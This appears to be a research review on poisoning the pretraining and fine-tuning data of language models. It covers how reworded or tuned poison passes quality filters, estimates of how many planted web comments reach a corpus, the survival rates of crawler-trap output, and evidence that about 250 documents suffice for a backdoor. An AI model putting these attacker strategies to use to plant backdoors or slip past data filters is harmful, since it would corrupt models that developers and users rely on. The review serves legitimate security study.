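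Six per cent is a large share, given that FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 8% of FineWeb. Rewording therefore added more than half as many pages as the filter usually accepts. But over nine in ten of the low-scoring pages still failed, because an encyclopaedic opening sentence doesn't make, say, a page of hotel prices educational.

A second test used 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the reworded versions a higher average grade than the originals in every area. In books and literature, a reworded page at the 25th percentile scored almost as high as the median original.

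Some of these higher grades may be deserved. A rewrite can remove leftover menu text and organize a rambling page. A shorter rewrite also fits more of the page into the 512 tokens that the classifier reads. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and that their figures are approximate.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had master's students in language technology grade 100 pages, with three students grading each page, using the criteria that FineWeb's developers had given to their grading model. On average, the students' grades were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that produced FineWeb-Edu's training grades. They conclude that much of the classifiers' weakness comes from over-generous training grades. But they had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap is probably smaller for typical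 pages.

The model rewrote the pages without access to the filter's scores. Anyone who guessed that filters favour encyclopaedic prose could have done the same, so the experiment measures how much a good guess about the filter helps, rather than how much access to it helps. Someone with the classifier could keep rewriting a page until it passed and would presumably do better than 5% to 7%, though the study does not measure by how much.

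Rewording a page can also damage the poison in it. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages in high-quality, Wikipedia-like English. The paraphrases kept about 65% of the planted claims that one company or product was better than another. In poisons meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, they kept the trigger only 7% of the time. An attacker could put the trigger back and test the page again, but planted claims need less repair because they are already ordinary prose.

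### Revising planted comments with the filter's results

Graf and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a white-box attacker would do. They gave GPT-4.1 a goal, such as spreading a false medical claim, defaming a public figure or confusing a future model about which company made it. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment to serve that goal, and the researchers inserted it into a simulated web page. They put the page through text extraction and the open Dolma 3 filters, then gave GPT-4.1 the results to use in its next attempt. The comments did not become significantly more likely to survive over successive rounds.

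One likely reason is that a short comment barely changes a long page's score. Let *f* be the comment's share of the text, *c* its average push, and *h* the average push of everything else. The page's average is then

(1 − *f*)*h* + *fc*

In the researchers' main experiment, a planted comment averaged 37.5 words, which makes *f* about 3.6% under a 1,000-word article. If GPT-4.1 rewrote the comment and raised *c* by a full point, the odds of being "good" would be multiplied by 2.7 for the comment alone, but by only 1.04 for the whole page.

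An attacker can do even less to get past the rule-based filters, which removed about 71% of the pages with comments before the quality classifier scored any. Rewording a comment won't help much if the page fails because of the site's own text.

Another possible reason is that many comments passed on the first attempt. In one example from Graf and colleagues, a page carrying an absurd claim about physics scored about 0.003, roughly 300 times its topic's threshold of about 0.00001, so further revision would have been pointless. Dolma 3's thresholds for some topics are low enough that this may have been common, though one example isn't enough to tell.

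A comparison with ordinary comments also suggests that better wording would have helped little. In the main experiment, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments. Matching the natural rate would raise survival by less than a third. A tuned comment might do better than a natural one, but if it is short, the arithmetic above still applies.

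The search may also have been too weak. Tamber and colleagues let their attacks score up to about 131,000 variants of a single text, and found that models could look misleadingly robust when the attacker tried fewer. A chatbot revising comments round by round almost certainly tries far fewer. A bigger search might find better comments, but it would still face the problem that the comment is short and the page is long.

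The experiment tested how comments were worded, not which pages they were placed on. Graf and colleagues point out that open recipes could help attackers choose pages, but leave open how much this would help. Choosing pages could matter more than wording. If 5.5% of pages with planted comments pass the filters, an attacker who could choose only pages that pass would get about 18 times as many comments through. That is an upper limit, because pages change and the best ones may not accept comments.

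For someone who owns the whole page, *f* is 1, so every improvement in wording counts in full. Tuning an entire article might therefore work even though tuning comments did not.

### Poison that has to work as well as pass

Most of these experiments measured only whether text passed the filter. For some poisons, the wording that makes them work also makes them look bad. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes poison designed to help a dataset's owner detect whether somebody had trained a model on it. The poison was meant to teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt without including the pair in the training data. The researchers searched by computer for texts that would change the model in much the same way as training on the pair.

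The method worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. But Bouaziz and colleagues made the texts without considering filters, and inserted them into data that others had already filtered. The example they print is a jumble of words, names and fragments. One of NVIDIA's public quality classifiers rated all the poisons low quality when they tested it. They believe further work could make the texts less conspicuous, but did not attempt it.

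This sort of attacker has the most to gain from access to the filter, since every draft would otherwise fail. They also have the hardest task, because making the text readable could undo the results of the search that made it effective.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tried to meet both requirements. They attacked fine-tuning, a form of post-training, instead of pretraining, and aimed to make a chatbot more willing to answer harmful requests. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite poisoned examples, and favoured versions that were likely to weaken the chatbot's safety training and scored well on DataMan, a public model that rates text quality.

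The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, discarded the 90% that DataMan scored lowest, and trained three chatbots on the rest. GPT-4o-mini then rated each chatbot's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which scored 1.28 before this training.

| Examples added to the clean data | Poison kept after filtering | Harm score after training |
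|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.73 |
| Openly harmful examples | 0% | 1.69 |
| Harmless-looking poison from two earlier methods | 32% and 39% | 1.94 and 1.67 |
| Tuned poison, starting from ordinary examples | 83% | 2.36 |
| Tuned poison, starting from harmful examples | 91% | 4.01 |

The filter worked well against crude poison but badly against tuned poison. The other two chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, scored 3.30 and 3.43 after training on the poison that started from harmful examples. Poison that started from ordinary examples was much weaker, and it affected Qwen2 no more than the clean data did.

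It is less clear how much of this success came from access to DataMan. The researchers repeated the process without the stage that rewrites examples to raise their DataMan scores. The proportion of examples with the top rating fell from 91% to 42%, but the harm score for Llama 2 after filtering fell only from 3.30 to 3.21. Fluent rewriting by a language model may explain most of the success. DataMan may still have helped, since the method also uses its scores to choose the final 100 examples.

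The poison was also far more concentrated than a web attacker could achieve. Discarding 90% of the 2,000 examples left about 200, of which 91 were poisoned, and nobody could write nearly half of a pretraining corpus by posting comments or articles. The study does show that text can score highly on a public quality filter and still do damage after training. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for pretraining, which would mean tuning poison against a filter such as DCLM's and then training a model from scratch on the text that passes.

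### From a public filter to a secret one

An attacker whose target keeps its filter secret has to tune drafts on a surrogate filter, and the result sometimes carries over to the real one. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the examples they had tuned against DataMan through two other public scorers, QuRater and DEITA. Both kept many more of the tuned examples than of the untuned poison, even when discarding 90% of the data, and the surviving examples still made the chatbot more harmful.

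However, these three scorers are fairly similar, since all of them draw on language models' judgements of qualities such as good writing. The classifiers in the Wikipedia experiment are even more alike, because all three share FineWeb-Edu's design. It isn't surprising that a change that raised the score from one also raised the scores from the others.

When the filters differ more, the benefit of using one as a surrogate for the other can disappear or reverse. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests of page format, shorter paragraphs raised survival under DCLM from 0% to 4.4% but cut it under FineWeb from 91.9% to 0.3%. An attacker who relied on either recipe to predict the other would have chosen the wrong paragraph length.

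*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English language models, compares four quality classifiers. The researchers hid 35 questions with answers from three benchmarks among 99,965 FineWeb pages, then ranked all 100,000 documents with each classifier. The DCLM classifier put all the sampled questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank exam questions highly.

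Gaperon's own classifier gave questions with worked answers no obvious advantage. It was trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, which do not specifically favour that format. An attacker who rewrote a false claim as a question and answer to suit DCLM's classifier would therefore gain little against a developer using a classifier like Gaperon's.

Research on fooling text classifiers in general also gives attackers limited reason to expect success. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reviews methods that tune a text on surrogate models and then try it on a model the attacker can't inspect. Few such methods exist for text. They all use several surrogates at once, and the earlier ones had low success rates. But they mostly swap individual words, whereas a poisoner can rewrite the whole page, so these results may understate what a poisoner could do.

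Text written to pass a public classifier will almost certainly pass a company's filter too if the company has adopted that classifier, as IBM did for *GneissWeb*. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has done this, and none of these experiments tested a company's private filter. The attacker's best option is probably to write a page that several public filters score well above their thresholds.

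## How much poisoned text survives from web page to training corpus?

The most complete estimate so far is that about 0.13% of an attacker's attempts to leave a comment on randomly chosen web pages put a poisoned document into the training corpus. When poisoning tools produce whole documents, some filtering recipes drop nearly all of the text and one keeps half, while deliberately faulty code passes more than 90% of the time.

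Experiments that train models on poisoned text often skip the filtering stage. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to FineWeb after Hugging Face had filtered it (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They assume that an attacker's documents can get into the corpus, so their results don't show how many would.

### Three chances multiplied together

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for comments with a method they call HalfLife. A planted comment reaches the corpus only if the page accepts it, the text extraction program keeps it and the filters keep the page:

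P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages and ran the extraction program that DCLM and Dolma 3 use. The program kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. When they ran the extracted pages through the Dolma 3 filters, 5.5% passed.

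0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, which makes little difference.)

The 5.5% combines three filters. Starting from a million pages, the losses look like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
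| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Pages with comments seem slightly less likely to survive filtering than other pages. The rule-based and English filters together kept 11.6% of them, whereas Ettinger and colleagues report that the same two stages kept 15.4% of all the pages they collected for Olmo 3. The two samples come from different crawls, so the gap may have little to do with comments.

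Most of the pages failed because of their own text. Only 7.2% passed even with their natural comments left in place, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

### From 190,000 pages to 6,500 comments

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which allows for a lower chance of inclusion, and think an attacker could reach that many with automated commenting.

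Their figure for the number of pages to poison overstates the work. The attacker's program finds no comments on 96.6% of the pages and can skip them, so it would post on only about 6,500.

An attacker who knew nothing about the filters could still reduce that number by commenting only on English pages. About 60% of the pages that passed the rules then failed the English filter, presumably because most of them were in other languages, so the attacker would avoid most of this loss. If the attacker's pages passed the remaining steps at the same rate as other pages, about 2,600 comments would be enough.

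However, a page that shows comments may not accept new ones from strangers. Graf and colleagues found forms that require no account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. The proportion was 21% for WordPress, which ran on most of the pages, and 6% for Facebook's comment system. These totals are far too large to come from the sample that produced the 3.4%, so the proportions are more useful than the counts. An attacker who never creates an account would have to search about 840,000 pages to find 6,500 open forms.

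Graf and colleagues also compare their result with Wikipedia, arguing that comments could affect 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, while all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3. This shows that comments offer an attacker a lot of space, but it doesn't predict what an attacker would achieve, because reaching 0.13% would mean commenting on every page that allows it. In a crawl the size of October 2026's (2.16 billion pages), that would take about 73 million comments. The two percentages also measure different things, since the first is a share of raw pages and the second is a share of pages that have already passed several filters. The comparison with 250 documents is more useful because it describes something an attacker might attempt.

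It also has a weakness, because Souly and colleagues' documents were made to carry a backdoor, while these comments are short and sit inside someone else's page. An attacker might need more than 250 comments to get the same effect, or might get a different effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments of this kind, but they did so to change the models' preferences between rival companies.

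### What could make the estimate too high

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because doing so could have harmed the sites or their users. They tested posting only on private copies of WordPress that allowed anonymous comments, and every attempt worked. Real sites may have moderators and bot protection that can't be seen in a saved page. If these defenses stopped nine in ten comments, the attacker would need to post 65,000 comments instead of 6,500.

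The formula also starts with pages that Common Crawl has already collected, but an attacker has to post a comment and then wait for the crawler to return. If the crawler returned to half the pages while the comments were still up, the attacker would need to post twice as many. Developers combine dozens of crawls, so the chance of a return visit should rise over several years, but so should the chance that somebody deletes the comment.

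Deduplication made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, but they presumably looked for copies only within their own sample. The Olmo recipe compares all its crawls, though that probably wouldn't stop this attack either. A page with a new comment is no longer an exact copy of its older versions, and the recipe keeps the latest of any near-copies. Comparing all the crawls would mainly reduce repeated captures of a page with the same comment to one.

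The largest uncertainty is probably the choice of recipe, because Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3. Its quality classifier kept 47% of the pages that reached it, whereas DCLM's keeps 10%. If pages with comments scored about as well as other pages, and the rest of the process were the same, a threshold as strict as DCLM's would raise the number of comments needed from 6,500 to about 30,000. FineWeb has no quality classifier, but it extracts text with a different program, Trafilatura, which may keep more or fewer comments. The large AI companies' crawlers and filters may differ from all of these.

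If an attacker faced strict moderation, infrequent crawls and a DCLM-style threshold all at once, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take about 600,000 comments on the assumptions above. Site owners or researchers might well notice a spam campaign that large. Graf and colleagues' result is best read as an estimate for sites with weak protection and a recipe that keeps a fairly large share of its input.

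### Adverts don't reach the corpus

Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts almost certainly fails to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though an attacker can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Ad networks fill their slots through scripts that run in the visitor's browser, and Common Crawl saves a page without running them. In the archived copies of 330,567 pages, the researchers found more than a million ad slots. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert.

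Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Only 5.6% contained readable text. None of that text came from an advertiser. About two-thirds was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray code.

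In the formula, the chance of surviving extraction is therefore close to zero, and buying more adverts doesn't help. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or other adverts that a site's owner approves. These are often part of the page's ordinary text and would probably survive extraction as well as any article, but an attacker would have to arrange each one with a publisher.

### Whole documents from poisoning tools

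Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often whole documents survive filtering. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and sorted nearly all of them into 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents. They also generated pages with two crawler traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Nepenthes produces nonsense prose, while Iocaine's pages contain little except titles and links. They ran the text, along with several kinds of genuine text, through their own reproductions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM recipes.

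| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

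Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb and C4 filtering more often than raw crawl pages did, mostly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. Among the raw pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb much less often than those pages did, and survived C4 about as often.

FineWeb's low figure comes largely from the rule about words without letters, which caused 97.2% of its removals of Poison Fountain text. Most of that text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removes real documentation too. The C4 reproduction, which doesn't include this rule, kept about half of the Poison Fountain text and half of the real documentation.

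Poison Fountain's ordinary prose survived filtering much more often than its technical documentation. In a sample of 50 of its text documents, 41 were technical documentation, and most of the others imitated news reports. FineWeb kept only 1.6% of the documentation but 13.0% overall, so it must have kept roughly two-thirds of everything else, about twice the rate for real English pages. This estimate is rough because it depends on a sample of 50, but it suggests that faulty text written as a news article has a good chance of passing FineWeb.

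Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to FineWeb without filtering them. They wrote the documents in styles such as changelogs, runbooks and software manuals, with file paths and commands in the text. If FineWeb's recipe drops 99.7% of real technical documentation, it might also drop many of these documents. An attacker could probably write the same material as plainer prose, but nobody appears to have tested whether the poison would still work.

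The crawler traps fail for different reasons. FineWeb's extraction program found no main text in 1,999 of Iocaine's 2,000 pages, which left nothing to filter. Nepenthes produces paragraphs that survive extraction and pass the common rules. FineWeb's additional rules, C4's rule about final punctuation, and DCLM's quality classifier each then remove most of them.

### Why DCLM's classifier accepts text that its recipe drops

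In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests, DCLM's classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English pages. But the full recipe kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, or one document out of 968.

The order of the steps explains much of this, because the rule-based filters remove most of the documentation before the classifier can score it. The classifier might have scored it highly, since a software manual resembles the classifier's examples of helpful answers more than a news report does.

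If DCLM's rules let through 13% of the text, as FineWeb's did, and its classifier worked independently of them, accepting 42.6% of what was left, about 5.5% should have survived. The actual figure is far lower, probably in part because the two steps remove different kinds of text. The rules drop the documentation and leave the news reports, and some evidence suggests that DCLM's classifier gives news low scores.

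The classifier also makes large mistakes on text that the earlier steps would normally remove. It scored 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the threshold, even though those pages contain no article. In the full recipe, none of these pages reached the classifier, because the language check removed 93.9% and the rules removed the rest. Li and colleagues took the classifier's examples of ordinary text from a crawl they had already filtered, so the classifier probably saw very little text like this in training. A developer who used it without the rules would therefore get much worse results than DCLM did.

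The DCLM figures also need some caution because the reproduction seems stricter than the original. Li and colleagues kept about 1.5% of their documents, roughly three billion out of about 200 billion. The reproduction kept 0.2% of the raw pages, or three or four out of 1,904. It also kept only 1.2% of the pages from FineWeb, even though those had already passed a similar set of rules. The newer crawls may contain worse text, or the reproduction may differ from the original. Either way, the difference between 0.1% for Poison Fountain and 0.2% for the raw crawl is too small to be meaningful.

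The 2.0% for Nepenthes is more reliable because it rests on about 40 documents from each version. At that rate, incoherent text survived DCLM's recipe ten times as often as raw web pages. Much of this advantage again comes from language, since 99.6% of the Nepenthes text passed the English check and only 24.3% of the raw pages did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the text then passed the classifier at about the same rate as the raw pages. The classifier averages over words and pairs of words, so it scores nonsense with a normal mix of words much like an ordinary page.

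### The filters don't check whether a text is true

None of the recipes removed Poison Fountain's text because of its mistakes. Annotators checked 158 of the text documents and found a defect in 70%. The reproduced FineWeb recipe kept 27 of the 158, of which 23 (85%) were defective. The increase from 70% to 85% could easily be chance with so few documents, but there is no sign that filtering made the text more accurate.

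One example was a baseball report with a real stadium, a plausible weather delay and a nonexistent team. A filter would need information about which teams exist to detect the error. The invented name barely changes the features that FineWeb's rules count or the score from DCLM's classifier.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained to recognise educational value, did no better. It gave Poison Fountain's text an average grade of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave to pages from FineWeb.

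Some older recipes filter by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. This helps against nonsense. Once the researchers had removed the HTML tags, only about 1% of the Nepenthes pages passed their perplexity filter. But Poison Fountain's text was more predictable than ordinary web text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb. Most of each document is fluent and correct, and a wrong fact doesn't make a fluent sentence much harder to predict.

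### Faulty code passes almost as often as real code

For code, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the filtering recipe behind StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming. The recipe removes near-copies, automatically generated files, files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, and markup. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a corpus of code that others had already filtered.

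The similarity is unsurprising because the faulty code is well formed. A syntax checker could parse 99.7% of it, and it referred to missing software packages less often than the real code in The Stack did (3.0% compared with 10.0%). Its mistakes are mostly in what the code does. In one example, the two branches of a condition are swapped, so the program writes out an empty value when it has a real one to write. The code would run, and a reader would find the mistake only by working through the logic or testing the program.

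Filtering left the proportion of faulty code nearly unchanged. Annotators found defects in 66.5% of the sampled documents before filtering and in 65.2% of those that survived.

These rates apply to code that is already in a public repository. StarCoder2's developers took files from repositories rather than web pages, so code that Poison Fountain serves to a web crawler would not enter their dataset unless somebody uploaded it to a repository. At least one existing tool automates such uploads. Removing near-copies would filter out little of this code, since Poison Fountain generates new text or code for every request and 98.0% of the collected responses were unique.

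### How much depends on page format

A blogger's home-made crawler trap did much better than Nepenthes or Iocaine. Common Crawl had archived 55 distinct pages of its nonsense. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran those pages through the recipes, 69.1% survived FineWeb and 63.6% survived C4. The pages passed every rule about form, and FineWeb and C4 removed only near-copies of other pages, but DCLM's classifier rejected the pages.

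The researchers imitated this trap using their own text. Their version passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time when its paragraphs ended with full stops, and 16.4% when they didn't.

The subject of the nonsense made little difference to FineWeb. The first imitation used word sequences from 19th-century scientific writing. When the researchers switched to modern web text, FineWeb's rate rose slightly, to 96.7%.

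C4 was more sensitive to the subject because it filters pages using a list of forbidden words. The scientific writing was Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, which discusses sexual selection at length, and the list rejected about half of the imitation pages. C4's 49.2% for the imitation therefore reflects Darwin's vocabulary more than the page format, and pages in the same format about geology might have passed far more often.

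For the same reason, a survival rate measured for one poison may not hold for another. Under FineWeb, the rates for Nepenthes and the blogger's trap differ by a factor of ten or more, though both generate meaningless prose by the same general method. Finding out whether a new kind of poison would survive requires running it through the recipe in the page layout the attacker would use.

### Attacks that are known to work

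Nobody has trained a model on the output of these tools. To test poison with a known effect, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took the documents from three published attacks. The first set was film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, meant for a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The second was code meant to make a programming assistant suggest insecure completions. The third was conversations meant to make a chatbot answer harmful requests when a trigger appears. The researchers paired each poisoned document with its clean original and compared how often each version survived.

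The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points across all the recipes and a separate series of individual filters. In some tests the poisoned versions survived more often. An attack on a chatbot may replace a short refusal with a full answer, and several filtering rules favour longer text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the two nearly the same average grade, 0.93 for the harmful answers and 0.95 for the refusals.

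The film reviews lost 3.4 points in the series of individual filters, entirely because the perplexity filter flagged the rare trigger word. The three text recipes have no perplexity filter, and the difference was zero there. That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews are very short and most recipes drop very short texts, so both versions may have failed every time.

All three attacks were designed for small, specialised datasets, and none of the documents was written as a web page. In the comparison, adding poison usually had little effect on whether a document passed filtering. That depended on the document's length and format, as it does for harmless text.

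### Poison already in Common Crawl and FineWeb

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. The documents came from 704 captures of pages at three addresses.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Blogger's trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The total covers only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The researchers left out 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl had stored from two websites run by Iocaine's developer, because no post had mentioned those sites. Including these documents would make the total almost nine times as large but would add little to any training corpus, since Iocaine's pages nearly always fail the filters.

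Poison Fountain's small count may be too low. Other site owners can send its text to AI crawlers from their own addresses, and the researchers could not find such copies by searching for distinctive phrases. Every mistake their annotators had confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, and the phrases that recurred also appear in genuine text. All three addresses with archived output belonged to the tools' developers, so the study can't show how much other site owners have contributed.

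The archived pages survived at roughly the same rates as pages the researchers generated themselves. The rates for the Nepenthes pages were 3.0% under FineWeb, 6.1% under C4 and 5.9% under DCLM. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain passed the StarCoder2 recipe. The four archived text documents were too few to give a meaningful rate.

The single Nepenthes page found in FineWeb can be used to check these rates against a real corpus. The released version of FineWeb stops at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. The researchers searched the parts from two crawls, which together had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. FineWeb's language filter had given the page a 98.5% confidence score for English.

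At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one of 36 pages should get through, so the real corpus agrees with the reproduction. But a single page is weak confirmation, because a true rate of 1% or 8% could easily have produced the same result.

If Hugging Face extended FineWeb to the first half of 2026 with the same recipe, at these rates it would probably include about 15 of the archived Nepenthes pages and 38 of the blogger's. The dataset would then have about 50 more pages of nonsense among hundreds of millions of documents. Neither tool is designed to plant a backdoor.

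## Is it the number or the share of poisoned documents that decides?

For a simple backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. In the largest experiment so far, 250 documents produced the same backdoor in a model trained on 12 billion tokens and in one trained on 260 billion. Other attacks need different numbers of documents, and the success of attacks that only make a model worse in general seems to depend on the share.

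### The percentage assumption

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues set the figure at 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion, and thought an attacker could reach it through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would affect nearly 0.3% of the corpus.

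The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and then post-trained them as chatbots. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The fourth was the backdoor for harmful requests. Its trigger often made the chatbot's answers incoherent, but it didn't make them less safe. The researchers then reduced the share of poison in the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest share at which it clearly worked.

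These models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the share or the amount mattered. If the share matters, an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would have to supply 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,680 tokens each. The attacker's job would be much easier if a fixed number of documents were enough.

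An earlier experiment with images had suggested that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained models to match pictures with captions and planted a backdoor triggered by a small patch on a picture. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well whether the dataset held 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it worked in datasets of up to a million pictures but weakened at two and three million, so the share can matter when there are barely enough poisoned pictures for the attack to work.

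### 72 models and one backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a DeepMind model whose developers recommended it as the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that much data.

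That makes eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which change the random choices made in training, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have done that with a backdoor for harmful requests, because a model without safety training tends to comply with such requests anyway.

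They measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a text has *n* tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary output from these models scored between about 10 and 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to damage the text noticeably.

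The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows results for 250 poisoned documents and 20 training tokens per parameter. The last two columns are approximate readings from charts that Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study, published with it.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity began to rise | Rise in perplexity at the end |
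|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The share of poisoned documents was more than 20 times as high in the smallest model's training data as in the largest model's, yet the attack was weakest in the smallest model.

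The attack failed in every run with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 is probably not the exact minimum. In the runs with 500, perplexity began to rise in all four models after they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the 100-document runs stopped at about the point where the backdoor starts to appear. The researchers tested no totals between 100 and 250.

The older results fit this pattern if the shares are converted to token counts. The gibberish attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 tokens were enough but 168,000 were not. This comparison is rough because the earlier study used short imitation chats and tested the models after post-training.

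If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays the same as datasets grow, the attacker has more places to plant text but doesn't need to plant more of it. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the results, concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than researchers had believed.

### Changing the share directly

Full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poison shares by continuing the training of an existing model. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family whose developers published copies saved throughout training, and started from the copy saved halfway through. They used a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

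The researchers trained the model for 300 steps of 1,024 text samples each, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. At the lowest rate the model saw about 300 poisoned samples, and at the highest about 15,000. When they plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned samples seen so far, the curves for the different poisoning rates nearly coincided. A low-rate run had trained on far more clean text by the time it had seen a given number of poisoned samples, but this made little difference.

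In another test, the researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made entirely of poisoned documents. Four batches were enough in every case, although the last copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Poisoned samples are less effective when many of them are in the same batch. The researchers tried batches that were 10%, 25% and 50% poison, and the attack required more poisoned samples at higher concentrations. A model's parameters are adjusted once per batch, so 500 poisoned samples contribute to only one adjustment if they share a batch, but to 500 if each is in a different batch. The researchers suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of adjustments on poisoned samples. Concentration hardly affects an attacker who posts poisoned documents on the web, because the developer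 shuffles the data. Pythia's full training took 143,000 batches, and 250 documents placed at random among them would nearly all land in different ones.

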